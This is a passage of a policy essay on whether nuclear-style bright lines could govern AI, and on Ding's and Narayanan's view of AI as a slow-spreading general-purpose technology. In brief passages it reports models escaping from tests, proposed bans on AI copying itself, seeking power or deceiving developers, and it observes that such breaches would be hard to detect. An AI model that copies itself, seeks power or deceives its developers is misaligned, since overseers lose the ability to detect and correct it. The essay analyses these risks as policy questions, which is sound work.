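With the same number of deaths, people were about 12 percentage points less willing to support a nuclear attack than a conventional one. That gap shows some aversion to the weapon itself, but it is too small to call a taboo. These results do not refute Tannenwald, because the officials who could launch nuclear weapons might have stronger inhibitions than the public. But they do suggest that American voters are not a reliable restraint on their leaders.

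*Atomic Aversion* also found that people who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies. This is closer to Schelling's explanation than to Tannenwald's. It is also slightly encouraging for anyone who wants a similar rule for AI, because states could keep to such a rule without feeling moral horror, as long as they could recognise a breach and expected it to lead to others.

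### No first use to refrain from

People use AI every day for ordinary work, so no state would consider a rule of "no AI". Limiting the rule to military AI does not help much. As Horowitz and Kahn point out in AI Frontiers, AI is not itself a weapon, and its most common military uses are likely to be ones such as helping people make decisions. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that an essay in Foreign Affairs describes as offering AI tools to Pentagon employees. An officer might use the same tools to summarise a maintenance report and an intelligence report.

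Armed forces have also used AI much closer to combat. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with more than 100 drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Some of the bombers hit could carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said AI took over guiding some drones when they lost their radio link. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, but outsiders could not establish what the model had done.

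AI has also contributed to attacks that kill nobody. Anthropic said in November 2025 that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Nobody treated this as a first use comparable to that of the atomic bomb. It looked like the espionage that states already carry out, done with fewer people.

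Even the facts can be disputed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and claims that India launched such an attack in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. An Indian air marshal denied at the time that India had struck a suspected nuclear storage site. A dispute over whether India had set off a nuclear weapon could not have lasted long.

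The harm may also come long after the decision that made it possible. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to a model's public release. If someone uses a released model in a cyberattack a year later, governments could date the first use to the release, to the attack or to some point in between. First use is even harder to identify in persuasion and economic pressure, because states have always written propaganda and undercut foreign manufacturers, and AI lets them do so more efficiently.

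### Gains too small to resist

Schelling also described what happens without a clear line. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he gives the example of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child puts his bare feet in and says that he is not "in" yet, then stands up, then wades. Schelling called this "salami tactics". A state that meets no resistance to a small intrusion can treat it as a precedent and go a little further. If it does meet resistance, it can call the intrusion an accident.

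A sensible government might never resist a rival that takes its influence in small steps. Suppose the rival takes 3 per cent of a state's remaining influence every three months, and that the state would lose 20 per cent by resisting. No single loss justifies resistance. After two years the state has lost about 22 per cent, so it would have done better to resist at the start. But resisting now would not recover what it has lost, and the next step would still take only 3 per cent. A line helps because the state can commit in advance to resist at a particular point, where its reputation and all future steps are at stake.

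China did something like this in the South China Sea. Starting in late 2013, it dredged sand to build artificial islands on seven disputed reefs, and it later added runways and missiles. Each load of sand was too small a step to justify a war, and no country went to war over the islands.

A leading AI power could combine many small steps. It might sell a neighbour cheap AI for running its ports and collecting its taxes, then ask for favourable treatment for its companies, and later for support in a dispute with a third country. Its hackers might break into a stronger rival's power grid and do nothing for years. It might also offer its newest models only to states that cooperate, which would work much like a blockade. Schelling pointed out that a blockade does little at first and its harm builds gradually, with no clear moment when it becomes intolerable. Similarly, a country denied a new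 model can still run the old one, so it loses nothing on the first day, but it falls further behind every month.

The gradual replacement of officials and soldiers with obedient AI would be a domestic version of the same tactic.

Such tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba gradually, but when it added missiles in 1962, the United States responded with a naval blockade. Schelling suggested that a state that cannot define its limits exactly might do well to respond unreasonably on occasion, so that rivals can't be sure which intrusions are safe. That advice is dangerous to apply to AI, because a state may be unsure whether an intrusion took place or who was responsible.

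### Whether AI needs a Hiroshima

In 1945 people saw what the bomb could do. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that within days of Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for an international body to control atomic weapons. Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) raises the possibility of a comparable AI disaster.

A September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, argues that no event has yet turned fear of AI into political action. Officials in Washington were alarmed when companies admitted that their models had escaped from tests, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. The essay concludes that such incidents are unlikely to produce lasting support for oversight, and that waiting for something worse would be too dangerous.

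This is probably right about public opinion, but Hiroshima had less effect than the argument implies. It prompted Stalin's crash programme and did not save the Baruch Plan. Eight years after the bombing, the American secretary of state still wanted to treat nuclear weapons like other munitions. Hiroshima made people horrified of the bomb, but the line between use and non-use also depended on what governments did afterwards, especially in Korea, where they passed up the first real opportunity to use it again. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the same essay, adds that the long record of non-use owes much to luck, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

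An AI disaster might not produce a clear lesson. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's CISAC, compares the danger to nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the immediate effects of an explosion. If terrorists released a virus designed with a chatbot's help, some people would blame the chatbot and others the terrorists or the laboratory that sold them DNA. Governments might also conclude, as Stalin did, that they needed more of the technology.

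### What happened to rules for hackers

A rule of "no AI" is out of the question, so any line would have to be narrower. Cyber operations are the closest precedent because, like uses of AI, they are frequent, varied and often deniable.

In 2015 a United Nations group that included American, Russian and Chinese experts agreed on voluntary norms for states, including one against knowingly damaging another state's critical infrastructure by hacking. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and cost companies billions of dollars. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly.

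Much of what worries governments most does not clearly break the norm. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. The hackers had not yet damaged anything.

No known cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of a bombing raid. States may be avoiding an act that would look like war, or they may find bombs more reliable. Restraint would fit Schelling's theory well, since mass death is much easier to recognise than unauthorised access to a network.

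### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the agreement was not binding, and he expects no formal treaty soon. But he thinks automated launch is relatively easy to prohibit. Such a ban would draw a good line in one respect, because whether a machine can order a launch by itself is a yes-or-no question.

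A breach would be hard to detect because it would be a change to software inside a command system, which no nuclear power would let its rivals inspect. A state that automated its launch orders to strengthen deterrence would want everyone to know, as North Korea did in 2022, but one that only wanted to react faster could keep it secret.

The rule also covers only the last step in a long process. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks supply information to them. An AI model might misread a satellite image at an earlier step, and the president might never learn that AI had shaped the warning. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that today's AI could also make a crisis escalate faster and overwhelm leaders with information.

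News coverage tends to focus on machines launching nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites headlines about a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, and argues that this fear distracts from more realistic threats. A president who had three minutes to approve the only option a model had recommended would still satisfy the requirement for human control. The Arms Control Association observes that governments have not agreed on what that requirement means or how to enforce it. The association wants them to make a formal commitment and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. The requirement is worth having because governments give up little by accepting it and it rules out the crudest danger, but a rival would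 have to take compliance largely on trust.

### Bans on what AI may do

Scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. In September 2025, a larger group signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

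These bans differ in how visible a breach would be. The victim of a cyberattack can often see the damage but, as in the Hugging Face incident, may not know who is responsible. If a model copied itself to a rented server, the copy would look like any other large file. Deception is even harder to detect, since developers who had been deceived would believe that nothing had happened. A ban on "seriously" harmful attacks also requires somebody to decide how much harm is serious, the sort of question that Schelling's all-or-nothing rules avoid.

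A more basic difference is that a government has to decide to use a nuclear weapon, while a developer can break these rules by accident. A rival could not infer hostile intent from the breach, and a state that did mean harm could blame a faulty model. Threats of retaliation are therefore a poor way to enforce these bans. Domestic law is better suited, because a regulator can enter a company's offices, read its records and punish carelessness. LaRoche and Panda similarly conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

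### Limits on automated AI research

The simplest rule for automated research would be to ban any use of AI in building AI, but every leading laboratory already uses it this way. Any other limit would be a matter of degree and, like the trigger for sabotage under MAIM, would have no natural threshold. Rivals would also find it very hard to check from outside how much of the work AI was doing.

Governments could instead limit something they can count, such as the compute used in a training run or the number of chips in a data centre. An article at AI Frontiers suggests that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors might well notice breaches that satellites could not detect. But like nuclear inspections, these audits would work only as long as each government allowed them.

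A compute limit would be arbitrary, but it could still work. Schelling observed that lines of latitude are arbitrary too, yet enemies can use them as boundaries because they are on everybody's map. The United States and the Soviet Union had little more reason than that to divide Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945. A round number in a treaty could become just as familiar. But it would restrain developers less each year, as a fixed limit on chips would, because they would learn to get more from the same compute.

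## The case that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects AI, like steam, electricity and computers, to change the balance of power slowly and to favour whichever country uses it most widely. He doubts that the state that trains the best model gains the most power. If he is right, limits on training runs make less sense, a state that falls behind will usually have years to respond, and a rival's breakthrough is a poor reason to consider sabotage.

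Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy comes to use and that people keep improving for decades. Ding stresses that such a technology does little by itself. A factory of the 1880s had one steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. These changes also required power stations, better turbines and people who understood electrical equipment. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David estimated that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and needed roughly another twenty years to reach half.

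### Ding's industrial revolutions

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against an older theory that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry and collecting the profits before others catch up. Ding thinks the industries this theory focuses on were too small a part of the economy to explain a country's rise.

| Period | The new industry that drew attention | What Ding thinks mattered more | Who adopted it best |
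|---|---|---|---|
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery | Britain |
| 1870 to 1914 | Chemicals, led by Germany | Interchangeable parts | United States |
| Late 20th century | Consumer electronics and chips, led by Japan | Computers | United States |

Ding gives less credit to famous British inventors such as James Watt than to the country's many machinists and early mechanical engineers, who could install and adapt iron machines in one trade after another. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, he told Schneider that the United States did not have the best research centres before 1914 but had a large supply of practical mechanical engineers, partly thanks to the land-grant universities. These engineers spread the methods of making interchangeable parts to sewing machines, bicycles and much else.

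A poll in the late 1980s found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat to national security. Japanese productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding blames the stall partly on the slow spread of computers outside the electronics industry, since Japanese universities trained too few software engineers and the country drew on little foreign talent. The Soviet Union had a more extreme version of this problem. It ranked very high in research spending and number of scientists, but a 1969 CIA report that Ding cites concluded that it lacked the natural, fast-acting processes by which new technology spreads through an economy.

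These cases do not prove the theory. Ding grants that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation, and the United States of 1900 also had a huge territory, cheap resources and millions of immigrants. An era's decisive technology is also easier to identify a century later than at the time. But the cases are consistent with one another, and they count against a common habit of judging national power by patents, prizes and star researchers.

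A lead in invention might matter little if a rival adopts the technology faster. Suppose one country has a new technology a year before its rival, and both adopt it at a steady pace, but the first needs 40 years to adopt it fully and the rival needs 25. The rival overtakes it in adoption two years and eight months after the invention. By year 20, the inventor has completed 50 per cent of its adoption and the rival 76 per cent. If full adoption raises output by half, and the two economies started out equal, the rival's is by then about 10 per cent larger. That is a real shift in power, but it happens too gradually to take a government by surprise.

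The shift takes even longer to affect military power. The United States had the world's largest economy by about 1890, but its army had only about 100,000 men in 1914.

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because China is worse at putting technology to use than at inventing it. I agree about small Chinese firms and their software, but not about factories. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If AI's largest gains come from machines rather than office work, China could have the advantage under Ding's theory.

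### Invention, application and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its transformative effects will take decades. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they consider electricity and the internet normal too.

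Much of their argument is about distinguishing four stages that the phrase "AI progress" groups together. Researchers invent methods and train models with new abilities. Companies then build products around the models. People try the products, and eventually firms, professions and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. A language model is an invention, a code editor built around it is a product, and a hospital that reorganises its wards around AI is an example of the last stage.

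One of their examples is software from the American company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed about two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Where mistakes can kill people, institutions have good reason to adopt AI slowly, even when a new model scores higher on an exam. Self-driving cars were also adopted slowly. Google started its project in 2009 but opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix only in 2020, because it had to gradually collect evidence of safety on real roads.

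In a World Bank conference talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argued that tests of models track invention and cannot show whether products are useful. Even counting users can overstate adoption. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

If AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, its abilities add to a state's power only after institutions reorganise to use them. A state could then lead in AI models for years without its army or economy becoming much stronger.

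### Adoption by armies

Michael Horowitz made a related argument about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), proposing that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but the United States and Japan used it more effectively in the Second, having built their navies' training and careers around flying. Britain also pioneered the tank. In May 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, but German commanders had concentrated theirs in divisions equipped with radios, and Germany defeated France in six weeks.

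His view of AI has two parts that pull in different directions. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), Horowitz thinks that AI, as a general-purpose technology, could favour first movers and also states able to integrate it at scale. The first movers may be states with excellent laboratories, while integration rewards those that can rewrite doctrine, retrain officers and buy software quickly, and large armies with a successful past often find this hard. The same work cites a RAND assessment from 2026 that cheap uncrewed systems may increase the value of sheer quantity, which would benefit whichever industrial power can produce the most of them. (RAND also expects sophisticated weapons to keep their place.)

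The fall of France shows that adoption can be both fast and decisive, since Germany had rebuilt its armoured forces in about five years. Horowitz's cases still establish that owning or inventing the best equipment is a poor predictor of who will win with it.

### No single finish line

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in several AI races rather than a single one. He was replying to the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, which was called "Winning the AI Race". The two countries are competing to develop the most advanced models, to lead in chips and data centres, to get the rest of the world to adopt their technology and standards, and to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one of these contests does not automatically carry over to the others.

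Kahl estimates that the United States has roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10. He thinks American models are also better, but that the difference is already marginal for drafting text, routine programming or answering customers. China could therefore sell slightly weaker and cheaper AI around the world and install it in its own factories while the United States kept the best models. He calls the likely result an asymmetric form of bipolarity. In his view, the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China made this result more likely, because "good enough" chips are most useful to a country competing on price and application.

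Other countries have reason to hope that Kahl and Ding are right. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that the European Union, Japan, India, South Korea and the Gulf states want an advantage in some part of the AI industry and expect using AI well to matter as much as inventing it. Europe produced three notable models in 2024, compared with 40 in the United States and 15 in China, so adoption is its more promising route. Segal is doubtful, however. He writes that the middle powers will never catch up if advanced models need colossal amounts of compute and can also speed up their own development.

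This is the weak point in Kahl's argument as well. His contests are separate only as long as a lead in models cannot produce a lead in the others. A sufficiently good model might design better chips and robots, and the country that had it could start winning the other contests too. Kahl's description seems to me more accurate for current models, which still need other people's factories and years of engineering to have such effects.

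### What businesses have done with AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks part of a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they have recently used AI. In the autumn of 2023, 3.7 per cent had used it to produce goods or services. The bureau later widened the question to any business function, which raised the figures, so the older and newer results are not directly comparable. On the wider question, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

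At that pace, about six percentage points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI in under five years. That is faster than electric motors spread through factories, but the comparison favors AI because a firm counts as a user if one employee writes advertisements with a chatbot, whereas a factory had to buy the motors.

Surveys of larger companies give much higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenues above a billion dollars. The Census figure is much lower mainly because most American businesses are small.

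| McKinsey survey | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI at scale across the organisation, among users | 38% | 44% |
| Agents at scale, large organisations | 27% | 40% |
| Agents at scale, smaller organisations | About 22% | 22% |
| Some effect on operating profit | About 37% | 37% |
| "High performers" | About 6% | 6% |

High performers are organisations that attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and call its effect significant. They were more likely to have redesigned how work is done, as the factory owners did with their motors. 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Ding's theory would predict this combination of large gains for individuals and flat results for firms at an early stage.

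The survey relies on managers' beliefs about their own companies, and McKinsey sells advice on closing the gap it found. The effect on profit could also have grown within the firms that reported one, even though their share stayed constant. Still, the share of managers who had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the previous year was about double the share who now reported that it had.

### From code to finished software

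Software should be the easiest place to see AI raise output, because programmers adopted it early and it improved quickly at their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool and when. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with one from the same week a year earlier whose activity over the preceding twelve weeks had been similar. Using developers from the year before avoids the problem that many who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

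AI coding tools have come in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code, the first agents edit files while the developer watches, and the newest agents work on a task unsupervised and return the result. The table shows the combined effect of all three, from the smallest unit of work to the largest.

| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
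| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release. Demirer and his co-authors estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all, as with a car's engine and wheels, and 0.25 is fairly close to zero.

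A simplified version of their model, with one stage of coding and one of review, shows how strong a limit this is. Let C be the amount of code and R the amount of review, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (my simplification, for illustration):

output = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, but unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent because the reviewers cannot keep up. If reviewers also become twice as productive, the maximum output doubles to about two and a half times the original level.

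The additional software did not find many users either. The number of new applications grew after mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, and slightly on SourceForge, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not grow on any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data are insufficient to tell which.

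The study is strong evidence that bottlenecks exist in software, but it leaves out most software that organisations write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because coding agents let it build its own. The study would also miss anything a military or an AI laboratory builds for internal use. Results also vary with the tools and the people. In a 2025 randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, coding agents made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive.

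A technology with weak early results may still produce stronger ones later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about ten years. That episode supports Ding on both the long delay and the rather ordinary size of the boom.

### If AI does the work of adoption

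AI might be able to do much of the work of adoption itself by studying how a firm operates, writing the software it needs, moving its records and training its staff, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. A company that already uses a model through the internet can also switch to a better one within days, without new wiring.

The GitHub study gives some support to this. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, and raised releases by 10 per cent. The agents that followed could also do parts of the work that comes after coding, and together the two raised releases by 30 per cent. The bottleneck had moved, although it was still severe.

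Faster adoption would make a lead in invention more valuable. In the earlier example, the inventor had a year's head start and needed 40 years for full adoption, while its rival needed 25. If both adoption periods were a tenth as long, the rival would still draw level after two years and eight months, but by then each country would have completed 67 per cent of its adoption instead of 7 per cent. At the end of the first year, the inventor's output would be 12.5 per cent higher, instead of 1.25 per cent, and the rival would have gained nothing. A government could do a lot with that advantage, and if the inventor's better model also sped up its adoption, the rival might never draw level.

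Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many delays have causes other than a shortage of skilled labour. Hospitals wait for evidence about patients, and AI cannot complete a clinical trial of a five-year outcome in a week. Courts have to decide who is liable, and workers defend their positions. Schneider reads Ding a passage by the historian Elting Morison about the American iron trade. In 1857, Morison writes, everything was ready for the change to steel except the people whose customs and rank depended on iron.

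I find this convincing for hospitals but less convincing for states that feel threatened. Ding's historical figure of four or five decades reflects choices by firms that mostly operated in peacetime and could wait. American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, after the government had turned much of the car industry over to war production. A government that believed its survival depended on AI could similarly waive rules and override interest groups, although it would also accept the failures that those rules prevent.

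### Uses that need no broad adoption

Some technologies give a state power without spreading through the wider economy. By the end of the Second World War, Britain had ten Colossus machines, early electronic computers that helped break the cipher of the German high command. They affected the war even though no British business had a computer. Nuclear weapons took a large industry to make, but the rest of the economy did not have to learn to use them.

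Hacking and intelligence analysis are the most likely equivalents in AI. The attack on Hugging Face used about 700 agents and didn't require any institution to reform. In cyber operations, slow diffusion can help the attacker, because a single team can start using a new model at once while thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies are still deciding whether to buy the defence. In that case, the institutional caution that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a reason to worry about a sudden shift in the balance of power.

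Horowitz's point about organisations still applies, but less strongly. Colossus was useful because Britain had built a system for getting decoded messages to commanders who would act on them. A state that used AI to break into a rival's networks would likewise need plans for what to do once inside, and against a nuclear power those plans would face the same limits on coercion as any challenger's. Still, training a few hundred specialists is a far smaller task than changing an economy, and it can be done in secret.

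### Benchmarks and forecasts

People who expected AI to remain an ordinary technology because its abilities would soon level off have had a bad year.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and the aim for itself. People can solve all of them. FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics. When the first FrontierMath problems appeared in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest of them to resist AI for several years at least. GPT-6 Astra, which achieved both of the later scores, went on to solve the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Epoch AI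 then declared the tier saturated. (Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.)

These results measure invention, so they do not refute the claim that adoption is slow. An advocate of the ordinary view can accept all of them and still cite the profits in McKinsey's survey as evidence. But the results do weaken forecasts that adoption will be slow because models cannot do certain things, such as work out an unfamiliar task without instructions.

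On the day of its release, the same Astra model also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, let it use software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. Narayanan is right that the product around a model matters a great deal, but here OpenAI supplied that product on the first day.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this shows AI is continuous with past technologies. This objection is correct. Even in the growth model with the strongest feedback, the leader has only a modest advantage for most of the period. Both views predict a slow start, so today's slow adoption does not prove the ordinary view.

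### Telling the two views apart

High test scores, large numbers of users and large amounts of new code fit either view. Evidence that favors one view over the other has to come from the later effects of using AI.

| What to watch | If AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology | If it breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a new ability to routine use in most firms | Stays at many years | Shrinks with each generation of models |
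| Finished products compared with code and drafts | Keep lagging far behind | Catch up |
| Productivity growth in the leading country | Rises by a point or two a year | Rises far beyond past booms |
| Leadership in models, chips, robots and exports | Stays divided | Passes to the leader in models |
| Military advantage | Goes to the best-organised forces | Goes to the best model, with little reform |

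National productivity is the most important of these measures, but it is the least useful as a warning because statisticians publish it late and revise it for years. The last row could change overnight, but perhaps in secret. A government that wants an early answer would do better to fund a repeat of the GitHub study every year and extend it to software that organisations keep to themselves. If releases were still up by only a third or so after two more generations of tools, the human bottleneck would look hard to remove even in the field best suited to AI. If releases had risen nearly as much as commits, and people were using the software, the long delays of electrification would no longer be a safe guide to how much time rivals have.
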